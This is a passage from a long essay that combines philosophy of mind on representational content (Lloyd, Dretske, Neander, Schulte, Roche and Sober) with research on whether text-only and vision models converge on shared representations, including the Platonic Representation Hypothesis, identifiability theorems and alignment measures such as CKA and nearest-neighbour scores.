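The rule also has trouble determining how specific a content should be. If Squint hunted birds, "a physical object is there" would always be at least as probable as "a bird is there". Comparing how likely different birds are to set off the detectors could instead make the content too specific. If large male cardinals at close range set them off most reliably, Squint's state would mean "large male cardinal two feet away", which would be false of a female cardinal even if Squint could catch and eat her.

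Aizawa's simplest counterexample is a set of dominoes in a box. Domino O knocks over dominoes T1 and T2, and domino R falls only when both T1 and T2 fall. R then topples a line of dominoes, and the last one starts a motor that moves the whole box. This arrangement meets all three conditions, because R depends on two signals, both signals depend on O, and R's fall causes something like behaviour. But R's fall is only a sign that O fell, just as worn tyres are a sign that a car's wheels are out of alignment. If R did represent O, representation would be so easy to achieve that finding it in a brain or an AI model would tell us very little.

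Someone who is deaf in one ear presents the opposite problem. They can describe a trumpet solo about as well as anyone else, so their states seem to be about the trumpet, even with only one channel. Lloyd could reply that the many neurons leading from the working ear are separate channels. But traced back, the signals in those neurons first come together at the eardrum, so on his theory the listener would be hearing vibrations of the eardrum instead of the trumpet. Lloyd never claimed that his conditions were necessary for all representation, so this case doesn't refute him outright, but it casts doubt on whether the number of channels is what matters.

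Adding a channel doesn't always narrow down what a state represents. Aizawa imagines giving a one-eyed Squint a second detector that doesn't narrow its field of vision. Squint has two channels, but still can't locate the light within that field.

### Functions and perceptual constancy

Karen Neander's theory explains the one-eared listener more easily, because it doesn't need a second channel. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Neander starts from what a sensory system was selected to respond to. A toad's visual system was selected to respond both to prey-like objects and to the light they reflect. But it responds to the light as a *means* of responding to the objects, and not the other way round, so the toad's state is about the objects. Hearing with one ear works the same way, since responding to vibrations at the eardrum is a means of responding to whatever made the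 sound.

Schulte argues that Neander's theory can make perceptual states about things too far back in the causal chain. Suppose toads need potassium, and a certain insect turns red when it has eaten some. Toads evolve to snap at the insect only when it is red. They then respond to potassium by responding to red, so on Neander's theory the toad sees potassium. But Neander wanted perceptual states to be about visible features.

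In 2018 Schulte proposed a solution based on perceptual constancy. A constancy mechanism keeps an estimate stable while the input varies. When a tennis ball flies towards you, its image on your retina grows, but the ball seems to stay the same size. Balthazar quotes Schulte's example of a toad looking at an object 1 cm high. The object covers 2° of the toad's field of view when it is far away and 32° when it is close, but the same cells in the toad's brain respond. The small moving object is present every time these cells work as they should, but no single retinal pattern is, so Schulte concludes that the cells' state is about the object.

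This still leaves the long disjunction of retinal patterns as a candidate, so Schulte adds that a state represents the most natural of its normal causes, meaning the least disjunctive. If several causes are equally natural, the state represents the most immediate one, which is why it represents the red surface rather than the potassium. This last condition also gives a reason to prefer the dog to its parents, which the argument from agreement lacked, but only by stipulating that preference.

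Garson thinks Schulte has narrowed Dretske's theory without giving a reason. Dretske's argument applies to any mechanism that turns many different inputs into one state, whereas constancy mechanisms, as far as Garson can tell, work within a single sense. Schulte could reply that he only meant to explain perception, but Garson prefers the more general theory. Garson also calls the naturalness condition ad hoc, because Schulte adds it just to remove disjunctions, while Dretske relies on the fact that some animals can learn new cues. As for the potassium, Garson says everyone already agrees that the toad represents the insect, and the remaining question is which of the insect's properties it represents. That seems right about the insect, but not about the dog and its parents, which are different objects.

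Schulte (2022), in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, replies that these criticisms fail and that Garson's Dretskean alternative faces two fundamental problems. One is empirical, and the other concerns changes in response functions, which specify what a system is supposed to respond to. Both worries are reasonable. Some sensory systems may be unable to recruit new cues, in which case Dretske's argument would not apply to them. And if learning changes what a system is supposed to respond to, R's content might change with every new cue instead of staying fixed on the snake.

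Balthazar's objection to Schulte is more damaging because it identifies something in the incoming light that also stays constant. A white surface reflects all the light falling on it, and a grey one beside it reflects half. Under light of intensity 6, they send intensities of 6 and 3 to the eye. If the light dims to 3, they send 3 and 1.5, but the white surface still looks white. One simple mechanism that could achieve this treats the brightest region in view as white. But being the brightest region of the incoming light is a property of the proximal input, and it is present every time the mechanism works as it should. If the white surface now gets light of intensity 3 and the grey one gets 9, they send 3 and 4.5, and the mechanism wrongly treats the grey surface as white because its state follows the light rather than the surface.

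Naturalness also does not clearly favour the surface. Being the brightest region is a relation between parts of the incoming light, but a surface's colour depends on relations too, such as the gaps between its electrons' energy levels, which determine the light it absorbs.

The objection applies well beyond colour. Whenever a system computes a state from its inputs, the inputs that produce the state share some property, if only that of producing it. This is true of every state in an artificial neural network. A theory must then rely mainly on naturalness to exclude such properties as the state's content, and here several senses may be more useful than constancy within one. Patches of light can share a simple property such as relative brightness, but a snake's look, rattle and smell have little in common except the snake, so a proximal description that covers all three will be much more contrived.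 This is a reason to prefer Dretske's version to Schulte's, although it needs the naturalness condition that Garson rejects.

### Whether probabilities alone could be enough

Lloyd's rule uses only probabilities and causes, and one might hope to repair it with a better formula. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober tested eight such rules. Each rule uses the possible causes of a state, and the probabilities connecting them to the state, to select what the state is about. Two of the eight are equivalent, so the table has seven rows.

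| A state is about X if and only if… | Can solve disjunction | Can solve distality |
|---|---|---|
| X is certain, given the state | No | No |
| The state is certain, given X | Yes | No |
| The state makes X more probable (and vice versa) | Yes | No |
| X is more probable than any rival, given the state | No | Yes |
| The state is more probable given X than given any rival | Yes | No |
| The state raises X's probability more than any rival's | Yes | No |
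| X raises the state's probability more than any rival does | Yes | No |

A rule "can solve" a problem if it gives the right answer for at least one set of probabilities that meets some modest conditions. Even by this low standard, no rule can solve both problems. Roche and Sober also combined the rules in 240 ways. Half of the combinations require a cause to satisfy several rules at once, and half require it to satisfy at least one of several. None of these can solve both problems either.

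The rule closest to Lloyd's picks the most probable cause given the state. It fails on disjunction because "dog or fox" is always at least as probable as "dog". It can solve distality in the same way that fog helped Squint. In Roche and Sober's example, the right cause has a probability of 0.676 given the state, compared with 0.632 for the nearer cause and 0.637 for a cause farther back. The nearer cause never occurs without the right cause, but the state sometimes occurs without the nearer cause.

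Rules that start from the probability of the state given its cause have the opposite trouble. Let b be the state, X the dog and P a retinal pattern. The dog affects the state only through the pattern, so

p(b | X) = p(b | P) p(P | X) + p(b | not-P) p(not-P | X).

The state's probability given the dog, p(b | X), is an average of its probability with the pattern and its much lower probability without it, weighted by how often the dog produces the pattern. In Roche and Sober's example, these probabilities are 0.993 and 0.103, and the dog produces the pattern about 60% of the time, so p(b | X) is about 0.64. Unless the dog always produces the pattern, the state will be more probable given the pattern than given the dog. This is a problem for the theories by Eliasmith and Usher on which Hohwy drew, because a rule based on their measure of information is equivalent to choosing whatever makes the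 state most probable.

These calculations assume a single chain from dog to retina to state. With two channels, the dog can be more probable given the state than either the image or the bark alone. But "image or bark" might still be at least as probable as the dog.

Roche and Sober consider three ways out. Turning the rules into merely necessary or merely sufficient conditions doesn't help, and neither does replacing them with rules based on correlation or mutual information. The response that they think has some promise is to change how one measures the support that a state gives to a hypothesis about its cause. A rule that picks the X with the largest value of

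p(X | b)² − p(X)²

can solve both problems. Roche and Sober admit that the formula looks strange, as there is no obvious reason to square the probabilities. It also fails if the disjunction test requires both dogs and foxes to make the state more probable, which is the normal case. So the formula shows that the eight rules and their combinations don't exhaust the possibilities, but it isn't a plausible theory of content. Artiga and Sebastián trace similar failures to an exclusive reliance on information, and favour adding functions. Functions are also what the dominoes lack.

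### Separate and combined AI models

Suppose someone moves Squint's two detectors onto different animals, still aimed at the same region. The detectors will still fire together when a lamp shines there, but neither animal will have a state that depends on both detectors. A text-only model and a vision model trained separately are like these two animals, so they would fail Lloyd's multiple-channel condition even if their kernels matched perfectly.

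A researcher could add a state that depends on both models. For example, a program could send an alert only when a vision model detects a dog in a photograph of a street and a text-only model detects one in a resident's separate report from the same street. The alert could meet Lloyd's conditions, but this would give content to the alert without changing either model.

A text-only model's states could still have distal content if the model fails Lloyd's conditions, because the conditions are only meant to be sufficient. The model may be like the listener with one working ear. Its single channel also carries many cues, since "barked", "leash" and "kennel" can all affect the same state, and Dretske allowed the different signals to come through one sense. The cues in one person's text converge on what that person was thinking, just as the listener's nerve signals converge on the eardrum, but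 the cues in two independent reports of an earthquake converge on the earthquake.

A vision-language model might have a state that depends on both pixels and words, although only experiments on such models can show whether it does. If either a picture of a dog or the word "dog" could trigger the state, it would fit Dretske's account. Lloyd's account requires the two signals to occur together. A state that the model uses to confirm that a caption fits a picture might meet this requirement. It would also meet the uptake condition, since it would affect the model's answer.

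Convergence on the dog would be harder to establish if someone wrote the caption from the photograph, because the photograph would then be the nearest common cause of the pixels and the words. Given the state, the photograph is also likely to be more probable than a real dog, because the picture might show a toy. On Lloyd's theory, the state would then be about the photograph.

Dretske's appeal to learning faces its own difficulty, because the list of inputs that can trigger a given state in a trained model is finite, though enormous. The model's connections no longer change after training, and it accepts inputs only up to a certain length. It can pick up a new word for dogs from a prompt that explains it, but that prompt was already on the list.

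Training strengthens a model's connections according to their effects, so it might at least give the model's states functions, which would distinguish them from the dominoes. But it isn't clear that these would be the right kind of functions. Tracking patterns of light is useful to a toad because it helps the toad track prey, and only prey can feed it. Training rewards a language model only for predicting text. If the model tracks dogs, it does so to predict words, which reverses the order that Neander used to explain why the toad's states are about its prey.

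## Why prediction from different data might produce the same structure

Text-only models are trained to predict words and vision models to process images, and neither is trained on the other's data. Yet their representations of dogs, wolves and teapots are arranged in partly similar ways. Huh and colleagues explain this with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks trained with different objectives on different kinds of data are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". They use "reality" to mean the joint distribution of the events that generate the data, which is roughly how often each event happens and which events happen together.

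The hypothesis is that good models become alike and that what they share reflects the world. The first claim is called the Anna Karenina scenario, after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike. The second needs its own argument, because models could also become alike by making the same mistakes.

### From co-occurrence to a shared kernel

Huh and colleagues give a mathematical argument that assumes an idealised world and applies to contrastive learners. These learn to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. The learner scores each pair by the inner product of the two observations' embeddings.

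1. The world is a series of separate events. Each kind of data is a one-to-one function of them, so every event produces exactly one picture and one text, and different events produce different pictures and different texts.
2. Let P(a) be the probability of observation a, and P(a,b) the probability that a pair of nearby observations consists of a and b. In a random pair, the probability of a and b is P(a)P(b).
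3. If a fraction p of the training pairs are nearby pairs, Bayes' rule gives the odds that a and b came from one of them as pP(a,b) / [(1 − p)P(a)P(b)].
4. The best possible score is the logarithm of these odds. That equals log [P(a,b) / (P(a)P(b))] plus a constant, log [p / (1 − p)]. The first part is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, of a and b. It is positive if they occur together more often than chance would predict, and negative if less often.
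5. A one-to-one function only relabels events, so it leaves their probabilities unchanged. The pictures of two events therefore have the same PMI as the texts about them and as the events themselves. A model of pictures and a model of texts will end up with the same kernel, up to a constant.

Suppose a river (a), a riverbank (b) and a bank that lends money (c) each occur with a probability of 0.1. If they occurred independently, any two of them would occur together with a probability of 0.01. If P(a,b) is 0.05, the river and the riverbank occur together five times as often as they would by chance, and their PMI is log 5, or 1.61. If P(a,c) is 0.005, the river and the lender occur together half as often as they would by chance, and their PMI is −0.69.

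English has one word, "bank", for both b and c. In the text model's data, "bank" has a probability of 0.2, and "bank" and "river" occur together with a probability of 0.055. Their PMI is log(0.055 / 0.02), or 1.01. The vision model has two values, one high and one negative, while the text model has a single value that matches neither. We can't recover the two original values from the word statistics, because many other pairs would also have produced 1.01.

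Real text can often restore the distinction with more words, such as "the muddy bank". Huh and colleagues accept that missing information matters, and give the example of the word "apple", which doesn't specify whether the fruit is red or green, while a picture would show it. They suggest that when one kind of data contains less information than another, models trained on the two can align only up to a limit set by the information both kinds share.

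Step 4 also has a less obvious condition: two events can't have a higher PMI with each other than they have, on average, with themselves, because the inner product of two embeddings can't exceed the average of each embedding's inner product with itself. The river example narrowly fails this condition. The two banks take up 0.055 of the river's 0.1, which leaves at most 0.045 for pairs of rivers, so the river's PMI with itself is at most 1.50. The riverbank's PMI with itself is at most 1.61, so the average is at most 1.56. No embeddings could therefore produce exactly 1.61 for the river and the riverbank, though they could come close. Huh and colleagues prove that an exact fit is possible under a strict condition, part of which is that no two different events occur together more often than chance. They think an approximate fit would be enough for convergence.

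### The colour example

To test the idea on real data, Huh and colleagues compared colours in images and in language. For images, they sampled 300,000 pairs of pixels at most four pixels apart from a standard set of small photographs. They treated each colour as a separate label, so the numerical closeness of two shades could not affect the result. They then calculated the PMI of every pair of colours and placed the colours in a three-dimensional space so that pairs with a high PMI were close together.

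The language experiment used 20 colour words in short sentences such as "This color is red" and measured the distances between their embeddings within each of two text models. One model had learned by contrastive training and the other by predicting missing words. After rotation and rescaling, the images and both text models gave roughly the same arrangement of colours as a standard map of human colour perception.

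Counts of neighbouring pixels and a model of text both place red near orange. According to the theory, they match because colours co-occur equally often in both kinds of data, but the study didn't compare those frequencies directly. They probably differ, since "black and white" is a common phrase, whereas most neighbouring pixels have similar shades. The example therefore supports the argument's conclusion better than it supports this explanation.

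### Three pressures towards convergence

Most models don't meet the conditions of the proof, so Huh and colleagues also propose three broader reasons for convergence. First, fewer representations are good enough for a thousand tasks than for ten, so general-purpose models have fewer ways to differ. Second, if there is a best representation, two large models can both learn it, but two small models may lack the capacity and learn different substitutes. Third, training tends to favour simple ways of fitting the data over the many complicated ones available to a large network, and Huh and colleagues think this tendency is stronger in larger models.

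These are plausible reasons for models trained on the same kind of data to become alike. But for text and images, the argument from capacity assumes that both objectives have much the same best solution, which is close to the hypothesis itself. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that models and their capacity are unlikely to explain alignment fully, because embeddings also depend on which items researchers choose to compare.

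*Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) gives some mathematical support for the idea that training itself selects matching solutions. The proof covers deep linear networks, which are much simpler than the networks in use because each layer only forms weighted sums. The standard training method, which adjusts the weights after each small random batch of data, leads two such networks to solutions in which every pair of layers matches up to a rotation, even if the networks differ in width, depth and training data. Most of the solutions that minimise their error do not match in this way. The proof also suggests at least six ways this result could fail.

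### What identifiability theorems prove

Identifiability theorems state when training must lead to a particular representation, and which differences between solutions can remain. Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025) explain the idea in *Position* with a program that renders images from hidden settings such as the type of object, its position and the lighting. Someone who sees only the images can never work out the settings completely, because different descriptions can produce the same images. For example, a colour could be stored as amounts of red, green and blue or as hue, saturation and brightness.

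Some theorems show that two trained models must match each other, and others show that a model must match the hidden variables that produced the data. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) calls the first property statistical identifiability and the second structural identifiability. The Anna Karenina scenario needs only statistical identifiability, but the Platonic hypothesis needs something closer to structural identifiability.

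In either case, the match holds only up to some transformation, and the type of transformation matters a great deal.

| Match up to… | What must be the same | What can differ |
|---|---|---|
| A rotation | All distances and inner products | Which directions correspond to which variables |
| An invertible linear map | Which properties one can read off as weighted sums of the coordinates | Distances and nearest neighbours |
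| A smooth invertible map | The information in the embeddings | Almost all of the geometry |

Even a perfect match between two models' kernels wouldn't show that either model has a variable for size. In the earlier example, one model had separate variables for an animal's size and distance, and the other used their sum and difference, each divided by √2. This only rotates the axes by 45 degrees (and flips one of them), so the two kernels would be identical.

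For language models, the theorems usually allow two models' representations to differ by any invertible linear map. This is a problem for comparing kernels, because such a map can change which items are close together. If the dog is at (0, 0), the wolf at (3, 0) and the teapot at (0, 2), the teapot is nearer to the dog than the wolf is. Halving the first coordinate moves the wolf to (1.5, 0), which makes it nearer than the teapot. Two language models could therefore make identical predictions even though different items are closest together in their representations.

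Structural theorems need stronger assumptions. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) proves that a network trained only to classify inputs can recover the hidden variables up to a linear map. The proof assumes that the hidden variables lie on a sphere, the members of each class cluster evenly around a central point, there are enough well-spread classes, and different hidden values always produce different inputs. Nelson and colleagues obtain a structural result for networks that reconstruct their inputs, assuming that the hidden variables are independent and that the process that turns them into data roughly preserves distances.

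For next-token prediction, *I Predict Therefore I Am* relaxes the requirement that text fully reveal the hidden variables. These variables are discrete concepts, such as a topic or a sentiment, which generate both the context x and the next token. The theorem gives

f(x) ≈ A [log p(cᵢ | x)]ᵢ + b,

where f(x) is the model's embedding of the context, each cᵢ is one complete combination of concepts, and A and b are constants. In words, the embedding is roughly a linear function of the log-probabilities of the possible combinations. The approximation becomes exact only as the text comes close to settling which combination produced it, so the theorem offers less for text that is truly ambiguous. The number of combinations is also a problem. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have more than a million combinations, far more than the number of coordinates in an embedding, so in general one can't recover all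 of the probabilities from it.

### A theorem for models of different kinds of data

The theorems above concern one kind of data at a time. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, prove a result for several kinds together. A JEPA, or joint-embedding predictive architecture, learns to give similar embeddings to inputs the researcher has paired, such as two photographs of one scene. A second part of the objective keeps the embeddings spread out, so the model can't succeed by giving every input the same embedding.

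The theorem assumes a finite set of world states, each with its own picture and text. It also assumes that any two states are paired as often in the picture data as in the text data. Training the vision model and training the text model are then the same mathematical problem with different labels. If that problem has only one solution up to rotation, both models must find it, even though neither was trained on the other's data.

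The pairs determine whether there is only one solution. Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, considers what happens when both members of every pair show the same state. Suppose there are three equally common states (dog, wolf and teapot) and each embedding is a single number. One model could give them the values 1.22, −1.22 and 0, and another 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41. Both sets have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, as the objective requires. Each model also gives any two pictures of the same state the same value, so both have zero error. But the first model puts the dog and the wolf at opposite ends, while the second gives them the same value.

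Larger worlds allow even more freedom. With 60 states and eight-number embeddings, the set of best solutions has 436 dimensions, and rotations account for only 28 of them. Li's objection doesn't make the theorem false, and Balestriero and LeCun's formal version allows pairs that link different states. But the objection shows that the shared structure has to come from those links. Pairs that only show the same thing twice can teach a model to recognise a dog, but not that a dog is more like a wolf than like a teapot. In the argument of Huh and colleagues, co-occurrence provides the links between states.

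Another difficulty is that the pairs in text and in images may link different states. Balestriero and LeCun prove a limit on how much misalignment this can cause. The limit depends on the size of the mismatch and on how clearly the best solution stands out from the alternatives. In 300 randomly generated worlds, the actual misalignment never exceeded 18% of the limit, so the limit is loose.

Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations*, conclude that there is still no general account of why trained models should share a similarity structure. They offer one for models of the same data, whatever their design or objective. They treat each model's embeddings as coordinates on the space of possible inputs, and measure distances in that space instead of among the embeddings. Two models then agree on every distance, just as two maps with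 different projections agree on the distance from Paris to Rome. But these are distances between inputs, such as images, so the structure the models share belongs to the proximal input. The result doesn't provide a common measure of distance for pixels and words.

### Which assumptions real data break

The one-to-one assumption fails in both directions. Many different photographs fit the caption "a dog on a beach", and one photograph can have many captions. Some sentences have no obvious picture, such as Huh and colleagues' example, "I believe in the freedom of speech".

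Captions can also be wrong. In *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) imagine a picture of a large black cat with a caption that calls the cat red. The caption leaves out the size and changes the colour, so only the shape carries over correctly. They prove that, for models trained on images and captions together, the best representation ignores any variable that captions regularly omit or alter. In *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023) show that when several kinds of data each reveal part of the world, joint training can recover the part they share, up to a smooth invertible map. Both results support a weaker version of the Platonic hypothesis, in which models converge only on what their data have in common. But they rely on training with matched examples,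 which separately trained models don't have.

Even one-to-one data would not produce the same structure if people photographed and wrote about different things. Weddings are probably more prominent in photographs than in text, and the reverse is true of tax returns. Suppose the data are unambiguous, but a ring and a cake occur together five times as often as they would by chance in photographs and only twice as often in text. Their PMI is then 1.61 for the vision model and 0.69 for the text model.

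The theorems also typically assume unlimited data and perfect training. Reizinger and colleagues point out that some theorems assume the altered copies of images used in training differ from the originals slightly and evenly in every direction, which doesn't fit common alterations such as heavy cropping. These gaps don't rule out convergence, and assumptions that hold only approximately may still produce approximate agreement. But we can't use the theorems to predict how much a particular pair of real models will agree.

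### What the theorems would show about distal causes

If all the assumptions in the PMI argument were true, the vision model's kernel would equal the text model's, and both would record how events in the world co-occur. But the argument assumes that events correspond one-to-one with pictures and with texts, so the kernel would equally record how pictures co-occur, or texts. Because an event and its picture would each determine the other, a state that tracked one would track the other perfectly. The assumption that guarantees agreement also removes the difference in information between a dog and its image. The agreement therefore can't favour the view that the models' states are about the dog (distal content) over the view that they are about the image.

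Huh and colleagues say that an event can be any variable that indexes the observations, so the mathematics doesn't require events to be physical. If someone numbered the photographs in an album and wrote a unique caption for each, the numbers would meet the definition.

In Balestriero and LeCun's more promising version, one scene can produce many observations. Each observation also depends on details specific to it, such as the camera angle or the choice of words. Under their assumptions, a model trained on separate observations of the same scene learns to ignore these details, so its embedding depends only on the scene. This resembles the constancy mechanisms that Schulte used to explain why a toad's internal state is about its prey rather than a particular retinal image.

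They also measured the effect, using photographs with five captions each. By their measure, the scene accounted for about 80% of the main part of the embedding in a text model trained on pairs of captions for the same photograph, and about 61% in a model trained on the same captions by next-token prediction. Next-token prediction links the beginning of a text with its continuation, which shares its author and style as well as its subject.

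The better result depended on the researchers already knowing which captions belonged together, which is information from outside the model. The captions for each scene also came from a single photograph, so the "state of the world" they share could as easily be the photograph as the scene in it.

The same limit applies to any two things that always vary together in the data. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) gives the example of texts in which sentiment and topic always change together. A method that learns from such changes can't isolate either one. Dogs and people's beliefs about dogs are a harder case, since the two agree in most text. In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) accept that models share a structure but argue that it may reflect the human conditions under which people produce all of the data. Identifiability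 theorems can't settle that dispute without data in which the world differs from people's picture of it, as it would if Poland moved its capital and few people noticed.

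## How closely text-only and vision models agree

Only experiments can show how much real text-only and vision models agree. The results depend on the measure researchers use, how many items they compare and how good the captions are.

### Three measures of agreement

Huh and colleagues used the mutual nearest-neighbour score. They found each item's k closest neighbours in each model and counted how many neighbours the two lists had in common. The score is the average share:

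score = (1/n) Σᵢ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k.

Here n is the number of items in the gallery, the set that the neighbours come from. A(i) is the set of the k items closest to item i in one model, and B(i) is the corresponding set in the other.

Suppose a gallery holds six pictures with captions, and one of them shows a dog. These are invented similarities between the dog and the other five items:

| | Wolf | Fox | Sofa | Cat | Teapot |
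|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision model | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Text model | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

With k = 2, the dog's neighbours are the wolf and the fox in the vision model, and the cat and the wolf in the text model. The lists share one item out of two, so the score is 0.5. With k = 3, the vision model adds the sofa (perhaps because both photographs show a living room) and the text model adds the fox, so the score is 0.67. With k = 5, the score must be 1 because both lists contain everything.

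Two unrelated models would also share some neighbours by chance. Each item on one model's list has a probability of k/(n − 1) of being on the other's, so this is also the expected score, roughly k/n in a large gallery. For the dog, with k = 2, the expected score is 0.4, so a score of 0.5 is barely better than chance. With 1,024 items and k = 10, the expected score is only about 0.01.

This score ignores everything outside the neighbour lists. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses every pair of items. It starts from the two kernels and subtracts averages until every row and column of each sums to zero. It then compares the centred kernels, K′ and L′, entry by entry:

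CKA = Σ K′ᵢⱼ L′ᵢⱼ / √(Σ K′ᵢⱼ² × Σ L′ᵢⱼ²).

CKA is 1 if the two centred kernels are proportional. Large entries dominate the sums, so CKA mostly reflects the broadest contrasts in the data, such as animals versus buildings.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) also uses every pair, but only the order of their distances. It ranks the pairs from closest to farthest in each model and correlates the two rankings. If the distances for dog–wolf, dog–teapot and wolf–teapot are 1, 5 and 6 in one model and 2, 3 and 9 in the other, the RSA score is 1, because the order is the same. A gallery of 1,024 items has 523,776 pairs to rank, and small differences in distance affect the ranking, not just large ones.

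### The 2024 result

Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures and their captions from Wikipedia and set k at 10. They compared three families of language models (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA) with several kinds of vision model. Each layer of a network produces an embedding, and it wasn't clear in advance which layers would correspond, so they compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reported the highest score.

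Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. But the highest score was only 0.16, which means that two lists of ten neighbours shared 1.6 items on average, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the shortfall from full agreement was noise or a sign of major differences.

They had first tried CKA, which showed only a very weak trend, even between models trained on the same kind of data. They argued that CKA is too strict, since it may not matter exactly how similar a model's representations of an orange and Bill Gates are. The trend also became clearer when they compared fewer neighbours. Their reason for changing the measure is sensible, but the best-known evidence for convergence therefore comes from a measure that shows it unusually well.

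### Correcting for the size of the models

Better language models also tend to be larger, and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that size alone can raise agreement scores.

One cause is width, the number of coordinates in an embedding. If embeddings have many more coordinates than there are items, random embeddings are all nearly at right angles to one another. Each item is then similar only to itself, and two kernels like this match even if the models are unrelated. By a rough calculation, random embeddings of 1,024 items with widths 768 and 1,024 would have a CKA of about 0.46. If the wider model had 8,192 coordinates, as the largest LLaMA model in the comparison does, CKA would be about 0.62. Real embeddings are not random, so the inflation will differ, but a rise in CKA with model size could come from width alone. The neighbour score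 largely avoids this problem because its chance level depends on k and n, not width.

The other cause is model depth. A 12-layer vision model and an 80-layer language model give 960 pairs of layers to search, and the highest of 960 scores tends to be higher than the highest of 288, even if all the scores are due to chance.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions, so that each picture had a random one. They repeated the whole search through the layers for each of several hundred shuffles and found the score τ that only about 5% of the shuffles exceeded. The corrected score is

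(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if the original score s is below τ. If a CKA of 0.70 has a threshold of 0.62, for example, the corrected value is only 0.21.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the pictures and captions from the 2024 study. It lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For a version of CKA designed to avoid bias, the correlation fell from 0.65 to −0.01. For the neighbour score, it hardly changed, from 0.85 to 0.84. They conclude that models converge on which items are near one another but not on the overall arrangement. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

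All 204 pairs still agreed more than chance on both the broad and the local measures, but agreement on the broad measures no longer clearly grew with the language model's ability. For linear CKA, this trend is better described as weakened than as gone, because the correlation was still 0.45.

Gröger and colleagues also report that models agree on which items are close but not on how close they are. They tested this with a form of CKA that counts only very short distances, and found no agreement beyond chance in most pairs of models. This test may be too severe. At such short distances nearly every item is similar only to itself, so the uncorrected scores were close to 1, which left little room to detect real agreement.

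The neighbour score is a lenient test. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) ranks measures of alignment by strictness and places neighbour overlap near the bottom. It also links all the items in each model into a tree with the shortest possible total length, then compares the trees across models. About 88% of the links that vision and language models shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour. The number of other shared links was above chance but showed no established trend with model size.

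### From a thousand items to fifteen million

In a small gallery, an item's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it. If there is only one other car among the 1,024 pictures, it may be the nearest neighbour in both models just because nothing else is close. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested whether the models would still agree in a larger gallery. They kept the same 1,024 queries but enlarged the gallery to a million Wikipedia images and then to 15 million web images. They also removed duplicates, since a copy of the query would be an easy match for both models.

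Their main comparison used DINOv2, a vision model trained on images alone, and a version of OpenLLaMA. With k = 10, the score fell from 0.135 in the small gallery to 0.008 in the largest, which means the two models' lists of ten share an item for about one query in twelve. With k = 1, the score fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

These scores are still far above chance, which is less than one in a million for k = 10 in the largest gallery. But Koepke and colleagues point out that representations can score above chance without converging, since identical representations would agree however large the gallery was.

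A larger gallery might make the test harder for any two models, so they also compared pairs of models that handle the same kind of data. With k = 1, agreement between two sizes of OpenLLaMA stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 at every gallery size they tested, and agreement between two sizes of DINOv2 stayed between 0.35 and 0.45. Two sizes of one model are an easy comparison because they share a design and a training method. DINOv2 and CLIP's image model don't share a training method (CLIP learns from images and captions together), but their agreement also fell far less than that of the text and vision pairs. The measure alone therefore doesn't explain why agreement between text and vision models falls as the gallery grows.

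The score did stay stable when Koepke and colleagues set k to 1% of the gallery size. To see why, suppose cars make up 1% of every gallery, and both models place each car closest to other cars but order the cars in unrelated ways. A gallery of about a thousand has ten other cars, so with k = 10 both models list the same ten and the score is 1. A gallery of a million has 10,000 cars. With k still at 10, each model lists only ten of them, and the expected score is 10/10,000, or 0.001. If k rises to 10,000, both models list all the cars and the score is 1 again.

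The two models are the same across these galleries. With 1,024 items and k = 10, the score measures whether models agree about roughly the closest 1% of items, the level of detail used in the 2024 study. With 15 million items and the same k, it measures whether they agree about the closest 0.00007%.

The invented case also shows that the real models share more than broad categories such as "car" and "building". If they agreed only on categories that each covered 1% of the gallery, the score for 15 million items would be at most about 0.00007. The actual score was more than a hundred times higher. Duplicates may explain part of the difference, since most of the large-gallery matches that Koepke and colleagues display are near-copies that their filter missed. Some categories also cover much less than 1% of the gallery.

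This changes how to interpret the Aristotelian hypothesis. Gröger and colleagues found that "local" agreement survived, but they measured it using 10 to 100 neighbours among 1,024 items, or 1% to 10% of the gallery. Koepke and colleagues call this coarse. The two groups use different words for much the same level of detail, and their results at that level are compatible.

Koepke and colleagues tested several other explanations for the fall. It persisted when they reselected the best layers for each gallery, used stronger or different models, or replaced the Wikipedia captions with machine-written descriptions averaging 478 words. It also appeared when they compared a language model with an audio model.

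A separate experiment shows a defect in the neighbour score. Koepke and colleagues added up to 12 generated images per caption to a dataset. The vision model then tended to list other images with the same caption as neighbours, while the text model had to list different captions. With k = 10, the score fell from 0.119 to 0.012, but CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66 and RSA between 0.56 and 0.59. The overall arrangement had barely changed, so we can learn little about the models from the drop. It is a good reason not to rely on the neighbour score alone.

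### How far agreement falls below the ceiling

A good yardstick for agreement between text and vision models is the same-modality ceiling, which is how well two good models of the same kind of data agree. It is more realistic than a perfect score of 1, which even two vision models don't reach.

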